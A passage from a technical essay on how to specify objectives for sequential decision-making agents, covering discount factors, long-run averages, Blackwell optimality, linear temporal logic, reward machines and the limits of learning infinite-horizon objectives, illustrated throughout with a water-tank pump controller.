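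Take two plans, and let $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ be the differences between their scores for the two owners. If the same step comes before both plans, each owner's difference shrinks by that owner's discount factor, and the agent's difference must shrink by a single factor γ:

$$w_1\gamma_1\Delta_1+w_2\gamma_2\Delta_2=\gamma\,(w_1\Delta_1+w_2\Delta_2).$$

If the second owner is indifferent between the plans and the first isn't, $\gamma$ must equal $\gamma_1$. If the first is indifferent and the second isn't, $\gamma$ must equal $\gamma_2$. So a single Markov reward can't combine two objectives with different discount factors.

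The agent can avoid this by multiplying each objective's weight by that objective's discount factor after each step, which requires storing one additional number per objective. After one day of play, play has weight 0.5 and work has weight 0.9. Starting work then scores 0.9 × 3 = 2.70, and playing one more day first scores 0.25 + 2.43 = 2.68, so the agent works. In this case, a single bit that records whether the agent has already played would be enough.

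Under this remedy, the agent's preferences at the first step permanently determine its choices. After 50 steps, the owner with discount factor 0.9 has less than 1% of the weight, even if both owners are still around and object. Pitis therefore suggests "historical discounting", which moves the weights part of the way back to their starting values at every step. This makes the agent slightly inconsistent, but in the work example it still plays once and then works if the adjustment is small enough.

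### Long-run averages

A designer can avoid choosing γ by maximising the long-run average reward,

$$g=\lim_{T\to\infty}\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}[r_1+r_2+\dots+r_T].$$

Behaviour A then scores 0 and B scores 1, however long the first stretch lasts. But B scores the same as a tank that is full from the beginning.

Hutter considers the discounted score from step k onward, divided by the total weight from that step, and asks what happens as k grows. If this score and the average reward both converge, they converge to the same number, for any rewards and any weights that never increase and have a finite sum.

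But the long-run average can settle when the discounted score does not. If full and low spells alternate and last 1, 2, 3, 4 hours and so on, the share of full hours approaches one half. With a constant γ, the discounted score keeps swinging between nearly 0 and nearly 1, because the spells eventually outlast the effective horizon. With the weights 1/(k(k + 1)), whose effective horizon keeps growing, the discounted score also settles at one half.

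Averages are also hard to work with because a tiny change in a policy can change its average drastically, as Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023) point out in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*. Suppose that the pump never fails, the tank starts full, and the controller pumps whenever the tank is full but never when it is low. The average is 1. If the controller rests by mistake in one in a million of the hours when the tank is full, the tank will eventually run low and stay low, so the average drops to 0. At γ = 0.99, the discounted score only falls from 100 to 99.997. The average is correct for an endless future, but with the earlier 30% chance that resting leaves the tank low, the failure takes about 380 years to happen.

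### Optimal at every γ near 1

David Blackwell proposed a criterion in 1962 that combines the strengths of both approaches. A policy is *Blackwell optimal* if it is optimal for every γ between some threshold and 1. Such a policy always has the best possible average, but early rewards still count. B is the Blackwell-optimal choice between A and B, and a tank that is full from the start beats both.

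Blackwell proved that every Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions has a Blackwell-optimal policy. Grand-Clément and Petrik outline the proof:

1. For a fixed rule with one action per state, the discounted scores solve a system of linear equations. Each score is therefore a ratio of two polynomials in γ.
2. The difference between the scores of two such rules is also a ratio of polynomials. It is either always zero or zero at only finitely many values of γ.
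3. There are finitely many rules and states, so there is a largest γ below 1 at which any two rules swap places.
4. Above that value the order never changes, so a rule that is optimal at one such γ is optimal at all of them.

For the tank, suppose that each full reading earns 1 and an hour of pumping costs 0.19. With the original pump, the best policy is never to pump if γ is below about 0.18, to pump only when the tank is low if γ is between 0.18 and 0.95, and always to pump if γ is above 0.95. "Always pump" is therefore Blackwell optimal. *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes that the discount factors always divide into finitely many segments like these.

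The theorem assumes finitely many states, so it does not cover the growing payment, which is different at every step. The best time to collect the payment is step 10 or 11 at γ = 0.99 and step 100 or 101 at γ = 0.9999. The best time keeps getting later as γ approaches 1, so no plan is optimal at every γ near 1.

Blackwell optimality can also be defined without mentioning discount factors. In terms of the *interest rate* ρ = (1 − γ)/γ, the score of a fixed rule near γ = 1 is a series

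$$\frac{g}{\rho}+b+c\rho+\dots,$$

in which g is the long-run average and b measures the rule's head start. Blackwell optimality compares g first, uses b to break ties, then c, and so on. Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026), in *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, prove that the number of terms needed grows no faster than the square root of the number of states, if the size of the rewards is fixed.

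### How near to 1 is enough?

If an engineer knew the threshold above which every optimal policy is Blackwell optimal, she could pick any higher γ and use ordinary methods. Raising γ until the optimal policy stops changing isn't a safe alternative, because the policy may change again at a higher γ. Grand-Clément and Petrik construct problems with only two policies in which the better policy switches any chosen number of times, at any chosen values of γ.

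A Blackwell optimal policy can be optimal throughout a range of discount factors γ and still tie with a policy that isn't Blackwell optimal. In one example, the first action gives an immediate reward of 1, the second is worth 6γ − 8γ², and the third is worth (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ². The first action is Blackwell optimal, and it is optimal at every γ from 1/2 up. But the third action ties with it at γ = 3/4, so a program may return the third action instead. The threshold above which every optimal policy is Blackwell optimal is therefore 3/4.

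General bounds use the fact that two different roots of a polynomial with whole-number coefficients can't be arbitrarily close together. Both 1 and the values of γ at which two policies change order are roots of such a polynomial, so there is a gap just below 1 in which the order doesn't change. For the tank with electricity costs, Grand-Clément and Petrik's bound guarantees the right answer only if γ is within about $4\times10^{-38}$ of 1. Such a γ is indistinguishable from 1 when stored as a 64-bit number.

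Allamigeon and colleagues get a much better bound by comparing only policies that differ in a single state. If there are n states, the rewards are whole numbers of size at most W, and all the transition probabilities are fractions with denominator M, then any positive interest rate below

$$\frac{1}{4WM^{n-1}\binom{n+1}{\lfloor (n+1)/2\rfloor}}$$

is low enough. For the tank, n is 2, M is 10 and W is 100 (after multiplying the rewards by 100), so the bound is 1/12,000. Any γ above about 0.99992 is safe, although the true threshold is 0.95. With each additional state, the bound shrinks by a factor of roughly 2M.

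Some problems need a γ that close to 1. In a construction by Allamigeon and colleagues, an agent can stay safe and earn nothing, or keep taking a gamble that earns 1 each time. Each gamble may start a chain of unlikely events, and if they all happen, the agent loses 1 per time step forever. With ten states and a probability of 1/10 for each of the nine events, refusing the gamble is Blackwell optimal, but a discounting agent accepts it unless γ is within about one billionth of 1. They also construct problems without randomness in which the gap between 1 and the required γ shrinks faster than any inverse power of the number of states.

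At such values of γ, methods whose running time grows with 1/(1 − γ) are slow. Linear programming is less affected, and Grand-Clément and Petrik show that it finds a Blackwell-optimal policy in polynomial time. No one yet knows whether a polynomial-time method exists for two-player games.

The same issue arises in training language models to reason briefly. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses discounting to favour shorter answers and warns that a γ too far below 1 can favour less accurate ones. For example, if a model can be right 90% of the time after 100 steps or 95% of the time after 200, discounting favours the shorter method unless γ is above about 0.9995. A Blackwell-optimal policy gives the shortest answers of all the policies with the highest accuracy.

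### Reasons to discount, and reasons not to

The best argument for discounting is that the agent may not survive. If it has a 1% chance of being scrapped each hour, as in the first section, then γ = 0.99 is exactly right, and the low weight on late events reflects the belief that the agent will probably have been scrapped by then.

This argument also works if the risk is unknown. Suppose the chance of surviving each step is either 0.9 or 0.99, with equal probability. The expected values of the two prizes are the same as in the table for the two owners, but this agent keeps to its plan. If it is still running after 50 steps, it has good evidence that its chance of surviving each step is 0.99, so it waits for the larger prize. Its beliefs change in exactly the same proportions as the weights in Pitis's remedy.

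However, a discount factor is only one way to model the risk that an agent won't survive. Lattimore and Hutter mention a proposal by Shane Legg and Hutter to drop explicit discounting and describe the risk as part of the environment. This is more flexible, particularly if the agent's actions affect how long it survives, but it only works if total rewards stay finite.

Discounting guarantees finite totals whenever rewards are bounded, and it also makes planning easier. Value iteration, a standard planning method, starts with a guess at the value of each state and repeatedly improves it. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ, so at γ = 0.99 the error falls below 1% of its original size within 459 rounds. Average reward offers no such guarantee in general. Grand-Clément and Petrik note that in some applications γ is only an artificial parameter that helps an algorithm converge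 or makes its estimates less noisy. In that case, the designer doesn't care less about later rewards, and she should check whether γ changes the policy she ends up with.

The main objection to discounting is that it gives events arbitrarily little weight if they are late enough. An hourly γ of 0.99 gives an event ten years away a weight of about $10^{-382}$, which a 64-bit floating-point number rounds to zero. By comparison, a discount rate of 5% a year corresponds to an hourly γ of about 0.999994. How much weight a γ of 0.99 leaves on the far future therefore depends on the length of a step.

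Hutter points out that looking five steps ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess, and that every horizon is too short for some task. Short horizons also discourage learning. If an agent repeatedly chooses between options with unknown payoffs, then for any γ below 1, the best discounted policy can settle permanently on the worse option. Trying the other option means giving up some expected reward now, and the later benefit may be discounted too heavily to make up for it.

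Pitis raises a related objection about fairness between generations. If every generation gets positive weight and the weights have a finite sum, finitely many early generations hold almost all of the total. This is less troubling if the weights are survival probabilities, because the later generations may never exist. But if they are sure to exist, a constant γ gives them almost no weight only because they come later.

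## What can temporal logic say about an endless future?

With any discount factor below 1, late enough events count for almost nothing. *Linear temporal logic* (LTL) avoids this problem by not adding anything up. It is a formal language in which each statement is either true or false of a whole endless history.

In *The Temporal Logic of Programs*, Pnueli (1977) proposed temporal logic for reasoning about computer programs. Earlier theories mostly described a correct program by the output it produces when it stops. That doesn't work for an operating system, which isn't supposed to stop. Its users want it to grant every request eventually, and Pnueli wanted a language for stating and proving such properties.

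The smallest parts of a formula are *propositions*, which are true or false in each hour. For the tank, they are "full" and "low". We can combine propositions with "and", "or", "not" and → ("if … then"), and with four temporal operators:

- *next* p: p is true in the next hour.
- *always* p: p is true now and in every later hour.
- *eventually* p: p is true now or in some later hour.
- p *until* q: q is true now or in some later hour, and p is true in every hour before that.

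Textbooks abbreviate these to X, G, F and U, but words are clearer here because F already stands for a full hour. A formula is true of an endless history if it is true in the first hour. Three of the tank objectives have short formulas:

| Objective | Formula |
|---|---|
| 1. Never low two hours running | always (low → next full) |
| 2. Full again after every low hour | always (low → eventually full) |
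| 3. Always full from some hour on | eventually always full |

Objective 2 is equivalent to "always eventually full", so it differs from objective 3 only in the order of two operators.

Pnueli's original system had only "always" and "eventually". These can't express objective 1, because no formula built from them separates L F F F… from L L F F…. In a note on *‘Sometime’ is Sometimes ‘Not Never’*, Leslie Lamport remarks that the two words mean in Pnueli's logic what they mean to ordinary people. Something is not always true exactly when it is eventually false. (Lamport had expected temporal logic to be "abstract nonsense" with no practical use.)

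### What has no formula

Objectives 4 and 5 can't be written in LTL, because every LTL formula describes an omega-regular objective and neither of these is omega-regular. Pnueli outlined a way to turn any formula into a description of such an objective, starting from the propositions and working outwards. "Eventually p" allows any finite beginning followed by a history that satisfies p. "Always p" is the same as "not eventually not p", and the other operators keep the objective omega-regular too.

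Some omega-regular objectives have no formula either. *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive* (Wolper, 1983) gives an example that, applied to the tank, requires it to be full at every even hour and allows any level at odd hours. An automaton needs only three states for this, two to track odd and even hours and one for failure. An obvious formula, requiring low and full hours to alternate, is too strict because it rejects a tank that is always full, which meets the objective.

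To prove that every attempt fails, let $H_i$ be the history that is full for i hours, low once, and then full forever. Wolper showed that a formula with n "next" operators has the same truth value for every $H_i$ with i greater than n. The proof builds up the formula one operator at a time:

1. A proposition depends only on the first hour, which is full in all these histories.
2. "Next" removes the first hour, which turns $H_i$ into $H_{i-1}$, but it also uses up one of the n operators.
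3. "Always p" is true of $H_i$ if p is true of $H_i$, of $H_{i-1}$ and so on down to $H_0$, and of the history that is always full. By the previous steps, p has the same value for all of these with an index above n, so making i larger changes nothing.
4. Similar arguments cover "eventually" and "until".

A formula with ten "next" operators therefore can't distinguish $H_{11}$, which is low in hour 12, from $H_{12}$, which is low in hour 13, even though only $H_{12}$ meets the objective.

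In general, LTL can't count in cycles. *On the Expressive Power of Temporal Logic* (Cohen, Perrin and Pin, 1993) gives a clear proof that, for finite histories, temporal logic expresses exactly the conditions that have finitely many classes of stretches and are *aperiodic*. A condition is aperiodic if, once any stretch of readings has been repeated often enough, one more repetition never changes the verdict. The even-hours condition is not aperiodic, because one more full hour before a low one always changes the verdict.

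The version of objective 5 whose counter stops at 255 passes this test. Repeating a sequence of readings keeps moving the counter in the same direction until it stops changing, so the counter never cycles. This version therefore has an LTL formula, though it would probably be hard to read.

One way to add what is missing is to let engineers define new operators with simple grammars. Wolper did this and proved that deciding whether a formula can be true at all stays in the same complexity class. The even-hours objective needs no new operator if the control panel has a light that is on in even hours, because "always (light on → full)" then expresses it. So what LTL can express depends on which propositions are available.

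### Verdicts in finite time

Formulas also differ in what a finite history can prove about them. Manna and Pnueli (1990), in *A Hierarchy of Temporal Properties*, classify objectives by how often a "good" finite history has to occur as the endless history unfolds. Manna (2009), in *CS256/Winter 2009 Lecture #5*, gives each class a standard formula, in which p refers only to the present and the past:

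| Class | Standard form | Tank example | A finite history can prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | always p | Objective 1 | failure |
| Guarantee | eventually p | The tank is full at some hour | success |
| Recurrence | always eventually p | Objective 2 | neither |
| Persistence | eventually always p | Objective 3 | neither |

For objective 1, p is "not low both now and in the previous hour". The negation of a safety objective is a guarantee objective, and vice versa, and the same holds for recurrence and persistence. Manna and Pnueli's definitions don't require a finite automaton to recognise the good histories, so objective 5 is a safety objective too, even though it has no formula.

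An objective that is both a safety and a guarantee objective, such as "full now and in the next hour", is *finitary*, which Yang and colleagues define to mean that the verdict is always known after a fixed number of steps. Every history has a deadline for its verdict, and there is a limit on how late these deadlines can be. Without a limit, some histories would still be undecided however many hours had passed. We could then start with a reading that leaves undecided histories of every length, add another such reading, and so on. The resulting endless history would never get a verdict, which contradicts the assumption that every history has a deadline.

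In practice, engineers mostly ask for safety. The documentation of Spot, a software package for temporal logic and automata, sorts a well-known collection of 55 specification patterns into these classes. 37 are safety formulas, 12 are recurrence formulas and only one is a guarantee. None is finitary, so there isn't a single pattern in the collection for which a finite history always settles the matter. (This will be important for what an agent can learn.)

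Safety properties alone make a poor specification. Manna and Pnueli's example is a pair of programs that must never use a shared resource at the same time. If the designer forgets to require that each program gets its turn, a system in which neither program ever uses the resource meets the specification. Similarly, a controller that never pumps satisfies "never pump while the tank is full". Manna and Pnueli recommend using the classes as a checklist. A designer who did so would remember to ask what has to happen as well as what must not.

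### From a formula to a plan

Suppose an operator wants to test the tank's low-level alarm. The tank should stay full until it is low for one hour, and it should then be full for the next two:

full until (low and next full and next next full).

The first step is to build an automaton for this formula:

| State | Next state if full | Next state if low |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting | Waiting | Dipped |
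| Dipped | Refilled | Failed |
| Refilled | Done | Failed |
| Done | Done | Done |
| Failed | Failed | Failed |

The second step is to pair the automaton's states with the environment's. The tank has two states and the automaton has five, which gives ten pairs, but only three still require a decision: (full, waiting), (low, dipped), and (full, refilled). In this combined process, called the *product*, the probabilities of the next pair depend only on the current pair and action, so the product is an ordinary Markov decision process. The objective is to reach "done".

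The third step is to solve it, which we can do backwards with the original pump:

1. In "refilled", pumping succeeds with probability 0.9 and resting with probability 0.7, so the controller should pump.
2. In "dipped", pumping leads to "refilled" with probability 0.9, so the chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Resting is certain to fail.
3. In "waiting", both actions eventually lead to "dipped", so the chance is 0.81 whichever the controller uses.

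The test begins after ten hours on average if the controller pumps while it waits, and after a little over three if it rests. The formula has no deadline, so the two plans score the same.

If the pump never fails, the controller has to use the automaton's state. Before the dip, it must rest when the tank is full, because otherwise the tank never gets low. After the dip, it must pump when the tank is full. This plan succeeds with certainty, while "pump only when low" succeeds 70% of the time. But choosing actions by value alone can still fail. All three pairs now have value 1, and pumping in "waiting" leads back to "waiting", so pumping there has the same value as resting. A controller that keeps pumping there never runs the test, so the planner must also check that its chosen actions make progress.

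Recurrence and persistence formulas need a different third step. For objective 2, the planner searches for a group of pairs where the controller can stay forever and keep returning to a marked pair, then maximises the chance of reaching such a group. The tank is already in such a group under either pumping policy.

### How large the automaton can get

A nondeterministic automaton for a formula can have a number of states exponential in the formula's length. Its right transition may depend on future events, as in the earlier automaton for objective 3, so planners usually need a deterministic automaton, whose size can be doubly exponential. As a rough example, if ten operators produced $2^{10}$ nondeterministic states, making the automaton deterministic could produce up to $2^{1024}$ states.

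In *Planning for LTLf/LDLf Goals in Non-Markovian Fully Observable Nondeterministic Domains*, Brafman and De Giacomo describe the same three steps for goals about finite histories and give the running time of each. Building the deterministic automaton takes doubly exponential time in the worst case. Forming the product and solving it then take time polynomial in the number of states. No method can avoid the doubly exponential worst case, but they report that these automata are often small in practice and that a planner can build just the parts it needs.

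Formulas can also be long for a mundane reason: LTL has no numbers. Yang and colleagues point out that "a holds for 100 steps" needs a conjunction of 100 terms. For the tank it would be

full and next full and next next full and …,

and the last term alone has 99 "next" operators. Written out like this, the formula contains 4,950 of them. Nesting the terms reduces this to 99, but a limit such as "at most 10 low hours in the next 1,000" is still awkward. Listing the allowed patterns would take more than $10^{23}$ of them, while a machine needs only two counters. Special languages for finitary objectives therefore allow numbers and leave the translation to a program.

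### Paying for past behaviour

A product turns one formula into one goal, but a designer may instead want to reward an agent repeatedly for behaviour that takes several steps. *Rewarding Behaviors* (Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove, 1996) does this with a temporal logic whose formulas describe the past. Its operators include "previously", "once" (at some time in the past) and "since". The designer attaches a number to each formula, and the agent receives that number as a reward at every step where the formula is true.

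Small differences in wording change when the agent earns points. If the designer attaches 1 point to "full", the agent earns a point in every full hour. With "full and not previously once full", it earns a point only in the first full hour, and with "once full", it earns a point in every hour from the first full hour on. To repair objective 1, she can attach −1 to "low and previously low" and add the condition that this has never happened before.

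The formulas can also reward speed. Suppose an operator sometimes requests a full tank, and the designer assigns 1 point to each of three formulas: "full, with a request one hour ago", "full, with a request in the last two hours" and "full, with a request in the last three hours". If we count points only at the first hour when the tank is full after the request, the controller earns 3 points if it fills the tank within one hour, 2 if it takes two hours and 1 if it takes three.

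To plan for such rewards with ordinary methods, the agent must track which formulas are true. Each operator splits into a part about the present and a part about the previous hour. For example, "once low" is true if the tank is low now or if "once low" was true an hour ago. The algorithm of Bacchus and colleagues works backwards through these parts to collect the facts that could affect later rewards, then adds them to the environment's states as labels. This produces an ordinary Markov decision process whose best policy is also the best history-dependent policy for the original rewards.

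Some rewards need many labels. If each hour's reward depends on whether the tank was low ten hours earlier, the agent has to remember the last ten readings, which can require $2^{10}$ = 1,024 labels. A different labelling would not reduce this number, because each of those readings will determine a later reward.

If the environment is large, building the whole expanded process can waste time. An *anytime* planner starts from the initial state, extends its plan until it is interrupted, and then returns the best plan it has. It may never visit most of the states, so Thiebaux, Kabanza and Slaney (2002), in *Anytime State-Based Solution Methods for Decision Processes with non-Markovian Rewards*, create the labels during the search. They use formulas about the future with a special symbol, written here as "pay", for "the reward arrives now". The formula "low until (full and pay)" gives a reward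 only for the first full hour. After each reading, the planner replaces the formula with what is left of it. A low reading leaves the formula unchanged, and the first full reading triggers the reward and leaves nothing of the formula.

A formula such as "always (full → pay)" would also be true if the agent were paid every hour, full or low. Thiebaux and colleagues therefore specify that the agent is paid only when the formula requires it. They also exclude "eventually", because a payment has to depend on what has already happened.

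### Reward machines

A designer can skip the logic and draw the automaton herself. In 2018, Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues proposed *reward machines*, which are finite automata that produce a reward with each move. A reward machine for repeated alarm tests has three states:

- In *waiting*, a full reading changes nothing and a low reading leads to "dipped", both with reward 0.
- In *dipped*, a full reading leads to "refilled" with reward 0. Another low reading costs 1 point, and the machine stays in "dipped".
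- In *refilled*, a full reading earns 1 point and leads back to "waiting". A low reading costs 1 point and leads to "dipped".

The agent can see the machine as well as the rewards, which helps it learn. Suppose the controller pumps when the tank is full, and the next reading is low. Whether the machine was in "waiting" or "refilled", the agent can use this one hour to work out what would have happened in each state: no reward in "waiting" and a loss of 1 point in "refilled". Without the machine, it would have to experience both cases. Alberto Camacho and colleagues showed in 2019 how to compile formulas from several formal languages into reward machines.

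These rewards depend on finite pasts, so they don't necessarily capture an objective about an endless future. For objective 2, we might give 1 point for each hour the tank is full. Suppose one plan keeps the tank full for exactly one hour in every 100, while another has an even chance of keeping it always full or always low. The first plan is certain to meet objective 2 but averages only 0.01 points per hour, while the second averages 0.5 points with only a 50% chance of meeting it. Better translations exist, but Yang and colleagues note that several have adjustable parameters and match the formula only as those parameters approach a limit.

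### Judging a plan that ends

Many planners produce a finite list of actions, but LTL is defined only for infinite histories. One solution is LTLf, which applies the same operators to finite histories. "Always" then means "until the end". In the last hour, "next p" is false because there is no next hour, while "*weak next* p" is true.

In a finite history, "always eventually full" and "eventually always full" are both true exactly when the tank is full in the last hour. Objectives 2 and 3 therefore become the same requirement, although they are quite different for an endless tank.

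Another solution keeps the usual meaning of the formulas and makes the history endless by repeating the last state forever. Bauer and Haslum, in *LTL Goal Specifications Revisited* (2010), study this method, which is common in planning. They also describe a three-valued logic in which a verdict stays open if different continuations would lead to different verdicts. For objective 1, the methods give these results:

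| History | LTLf, ordinary next | LTLf, weak next | Last hour repeated | Three-valued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L F | met | met | met | open |
| F L | failed | met | failed | open |
| L L F | failed | failed | failed | failed |

Bauer and Haslum prove that repeating the last state agrees with LTLf on every formula without "next" or "weak next". Repeating the last state also preserves every equivalence between ordinary LTL formulas, so a planner can simplify formulas in the usual way. But it adds some equivalences that aren't true in general. For example, "from some hour on, at least one of the two tanks is always full" normally allows the tanks to take turns being full. If the last state repeats forever, one particular tank must stay full.

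Some reasonable goals also become impossible. "Always eventually full and always eventually low" describes a tank whose alarm is tested again and again, but no finite plan can achieve it if the plan's last state repeats forever. A planner can at least detect such goals in advance by checking only the formula.

Bauer and Haslum defend the method by arguing that classical planning assumes only the planned actions change anything. This assumption is reasonable for one of their examples, a set of lifts that must not leave a VIP waiting while picking up another passenger from the same floor, because the lifts can stop once everyone has arrived. It gives the wrong answer for the tank. A plan that fills the tank and then ends would count as meeting objective 3, even though the tank eventually runs low and stays low with the pump off.

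### Degrees and trade-offs

An LTL formula is finite, but it is either true or false of every infinite history. LTL has no discount factor, so a failure in a thousand years counts as much as one tomorrow. A planner can also check whether two formulas are equivalent or whether a goal is contradictory, which is difficult with a hand-written reward.

The main drawback is that a formula can only be satisfied or violated. With the original pump, every policy has value 0 on objective 1, so the formula gives no basis for choosing between policies. But starting from a full reading, the first pair of low hours arrives after 110 hours on average under "always pump", and after about 43 under "pump only when low". Joining several requirements with "and" makes this worse, because failing one counts the same as failing all of them.

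Pnueli was aware of the limitation, but he set aside the question of whether a system will respond within microseconds or within ten seconds. Researchers have since developed several quantitative versions of temporal logic. In the versions by Shaull Almagor, Udi Boker and Orna Kupferman, a formula has a value between 0 and 1. The value of "eventually full" can then decrease the longer the tank takes to fill. With a discount factor of 0.99 per hour, the value is about 0.90 if the tank fills after 10 hours and 0.37 if it fills after 100.

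In 2017, Michael Littman and colleagues proposed a logic whose operators can expire at random. Suppose the "always" in objective 1 has a 1% chance of expiring after each hour, and only failures before it expires count. Starting from a full reading, "always pump" then succeeds with probability 53% and "pump only when low" with probability 31%. This separates the policies sensibly, but the chance of expiry acts as a discount factor, so a failure ten years away again has almost no weight.

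A designer can handle trade-offs between formulas by assigning points to each one and maximising the expected total, but she then has to decide how many points each formula is worth. I think it's often better to require the formula to hold and optimise something else. For example, a controller could choose, from the policies that are certain to meet objective 2, one with the smallest long-run share of low hours. This selects "always pump" over "pump only when low", which the formula alone can't do.

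Recent planning agents use LTL mostly to state tasks and to block bad steps. DeepLTL, which Mathias Jackermeier and Alessandro Abate presented in 2025, trains one policy that can follow formulas absent from its training. For each new formula, it builds an automaton, chooses an accepting path through it, and gives the policy the propositions to make true and those to avoid for that path.

SELP, by Yi Wu and colleagues (also 2025), uses a language model to plan for robots. The model translates an English instruction into several formulas, and the system groups the equivalent ones and takes its formula from the largest group. It then prevents the model from adding any step to the plan that would violate that formula. Choosing the largest group removes occasional translation errors, but it can't detect a mistake that most of the translations share. It also doesn't help if the propositions are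 wrong. For example, the readings from a gauge stuck on "full" satisfy all three tank formulas regardless of what is in the tank.

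## What can finite experience establish about an objective that never ends?

A planner that knows the pump's probabilities can often calculate how likely a policy is to meet an objective that never ends. A controller that has to learn those probabilities by trial has only a finite record, but the objective also depends on everything that happens after the record ends. Whether the record is enough depends on how much events in the far future can still change the score.

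### Scores that settle

*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) calls an objective *uniformly continuous* if, for every tolerance ε > 0, there is a number of steps H such that any two infinite histories that agree for the first H steps have scores within ε of each other. If there are finitely many possible observations and actions, every continuous objective is uniformly continuous, so we can just say "continuous".

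Discounted reward is continuous. Suppose every reward is between 0 and R. Two histories w and w′ that agree for H steps earn the same rewards during those steps, so only later rewards can separate their scores:

$$|U(w)-U(w')| \le R\,(\gamma^H+\gamma^{H+1}+\dots)=\frac{R\,\gamma^H}{1-\gamma}.$$

If γ is 0.99 and R is 1, the highest possible score is 100. Two histories that agree for the first 917 hours, or about 38 days, then have scores within 0.01 of each other.

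Suppose an agent scores 1 if it ever presses a certain button and 0 if it never does. However many days pass without a press, the agent may still press it the next day. Two histories can therefore be identical for any finite number of days and still have scores that differ by 1, so this objective is not continuous.

A yes-or-no objective has only the scores 0 and 1, so histories whose scores are within 1/2 of each other have the same verdict. Such an objective is therefore continuous exactly when it is finitary, meaning that the verdict is always known after a fixed number of steps. None of the five tank objectives is continuous or satisfies Pitis's horizon continuity, because a tank can be full for any number of hours and then low forever. The long-run share of full hours isn't continuous either, since it is 0 for such a tank and 1 for one that is always full.

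### The procrastination paradox

A discontinuous objective can cause trouble even if there is nothing to learn. Each morning, the agent with the button decides whether to press it. If it expects to press tomorrow, it loses nothing by waiting, because a press on any day scores 1. The next morning, it can reason the same way. An agent that does this every day never presses the button and scores 0, although waiting looked as good as pressing each time. This is the *procrastination paradox*. The alarm-test controller in the previous section had the same problem when it kept pumping and so never started its test.

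One remedy is to break ties in favour of pressing now, but this fails if the agent has even a slight reason to wait. Suppose a day without a press earns 1 point and a day with a press earns 0, with a discount factor of 1/2 per day. Never pressing costs 10 points. An agent that presses only once gets these scores:

| Day of the press | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 1.998 |
| Never | −8 |

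Each additional day of waiting raises the score, but waiting forever gives the worst score, so no policy is best. The same is true of Hutter's growing payment in the first section. By contrast, a continuous objective in a finite Markov decision process always has a best policy.

### Does a program have to be able to calculate the score?

A program can read only finitely many steps of an endless history before it answers, so at best it can approximate the history's score to any precision we request. Suppose we request a precision of ε and the program stops after reading H steps. It would give the same answer for every history with the same first H steps, so the scores of all these histories are within 2ε of each other. A score that a program can calculate in this sense must therefore be continuous.

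Yang and colleagues also show how to find a value of H that works for every history. A second program tries H = 1, 2, 3 and so on. For each H, it runs the first program on all histories of length H, and it stops at the first H for which no run needs a further step of the history.

A discounted score can be continuous even if no program can calculate it. This would happen if a designer made the reward for a full hour depend on an endless sequence of digits that no program can generate.

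The objective "press the button at some time" is easy to understand, but no program can calculate its score. People disagree about whether this is a good reason to reject such objectives.

The argument for keeping discontinuous objectives is that an agent never has to score a complete endless history. It only needs average scores, given what it knows, and a program can sometimes calculate these even if it can't calculate the scores themselves. For example, "always pump" meets objective 5 with probability 80/81, which we found in the first section by solving one quadratic equation. A framework by the philosopher Richard Jeffrey and the mathematician Ethan Bolker assigns values directly to propositions, such as "someone presses the button this week", so it doesn't need a score for every complete history. Excluding discontinuous objectives would also exclude preferences that people seem to have,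 since somebody may want a thing to happen eventually without caring when.

One reply is that the agent can easily calculate these averages only if its beliefs are convenient. Suppose somebody chooses a computer program at random, and a machine presses the button on day n if that program stops after exactly n steps. The agent can calculate the probability of any finite history to arbitrary precision. But the probability that the machine ever presses the button is the probability that a random program stops, which no program can calculate to arbitrary precision.

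Another reply is to describe the world in less detail, but this doesn't remove the difficulty. If only the press matters, we could describe the world with two outcomes, "pressed at some time" and "never pressed", and the score would be trivial. But the agent sees one day at a time, and it can't observe "never pressed" on any day. It would still need a more detailed description to connect its observations to the two outcomes.

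Continuity seems too strict a requirement for planning. A planner that knows the probabilities in a finite environment can calculate the best chance of meeting any omega-regular objective, even one that isn't continuous. The case for requiring continuity is much stronger when the agent has to learn the probabilities.

### Two tanks that look alike

The standard guarantee for a learning algorithm is that it is *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. The designer chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. After N samples of the environment, the algorithm returns a policy whose value must, with probability at least 1 − δ, be within ε of the best possible. N may depend on ε, δ, the objective and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, because the agent doesn't know them. In their earlier paper on LTL, Yang and colleagues also require N to be at most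 polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ and the numbers of states and actions.

The proof that this guarantee is impossible for many objectives uses two environments that differ only in what happens after a rare event. In a version with two tanks, each tank starts full and has a control switch with two unmarked positions, A and B. In the good position, a safety valve locks with probability p each hour, after which the tank stays full forever. In the bad position, a pipe bursts with the same probability p each hour, after which the tank stays low forever. Until one of these events happens, the tank stays full and nothing changes. A is the good position in the first tank, and B is the good position in the second.

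An agent that knows which tank it has can keep it full forever with probability 1. An agent that doesn't know has to learn from samples:

1. Any policy's chances of success in the two tanks add up to 1. A valve locks or a pipe bursts eventually, and the switch position at that hour is good in one tank and bad in the other. If ε is below 1/2, no policy is therefore within ε of the best in both tanks.
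2. If the agent has seen neither event, its record is equally likely in both tanks. In at least one of them, it therefore returns a bad policy with probability at least 1/2.
3. Each sample shows neither event with probability at least 1 − p, so N samples in a row show neither with probability at least $(1-p)^N$.
4. In one of the tanks, the agent therefore fails with probability at least $\tfrac12(1-p)^N$. For this to be at most δ, we need

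$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}.$$

For δ = 0.1, this gives:

| Probability p of the rare event | Samples needed | Time at one sample per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 16 | 16 hours |
| 0.001 | about 1,600 | 67 days |
| 0.000001 | about 1.6 million | 184 years |

The agent doesn't know p, so it can't tell which row applies. If it takes a million samples and p is one in a billion, it will probably see nothing. In one of the two tanks it then fails at least 49.9% of the time, so tossing a coin at the start would do about as well.

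The bound holds even if the agent can sample any action in any state without first having to reach that state, and can reset the tank as often as it likes. A real tank couldn't be reset at will after a pipe burst.

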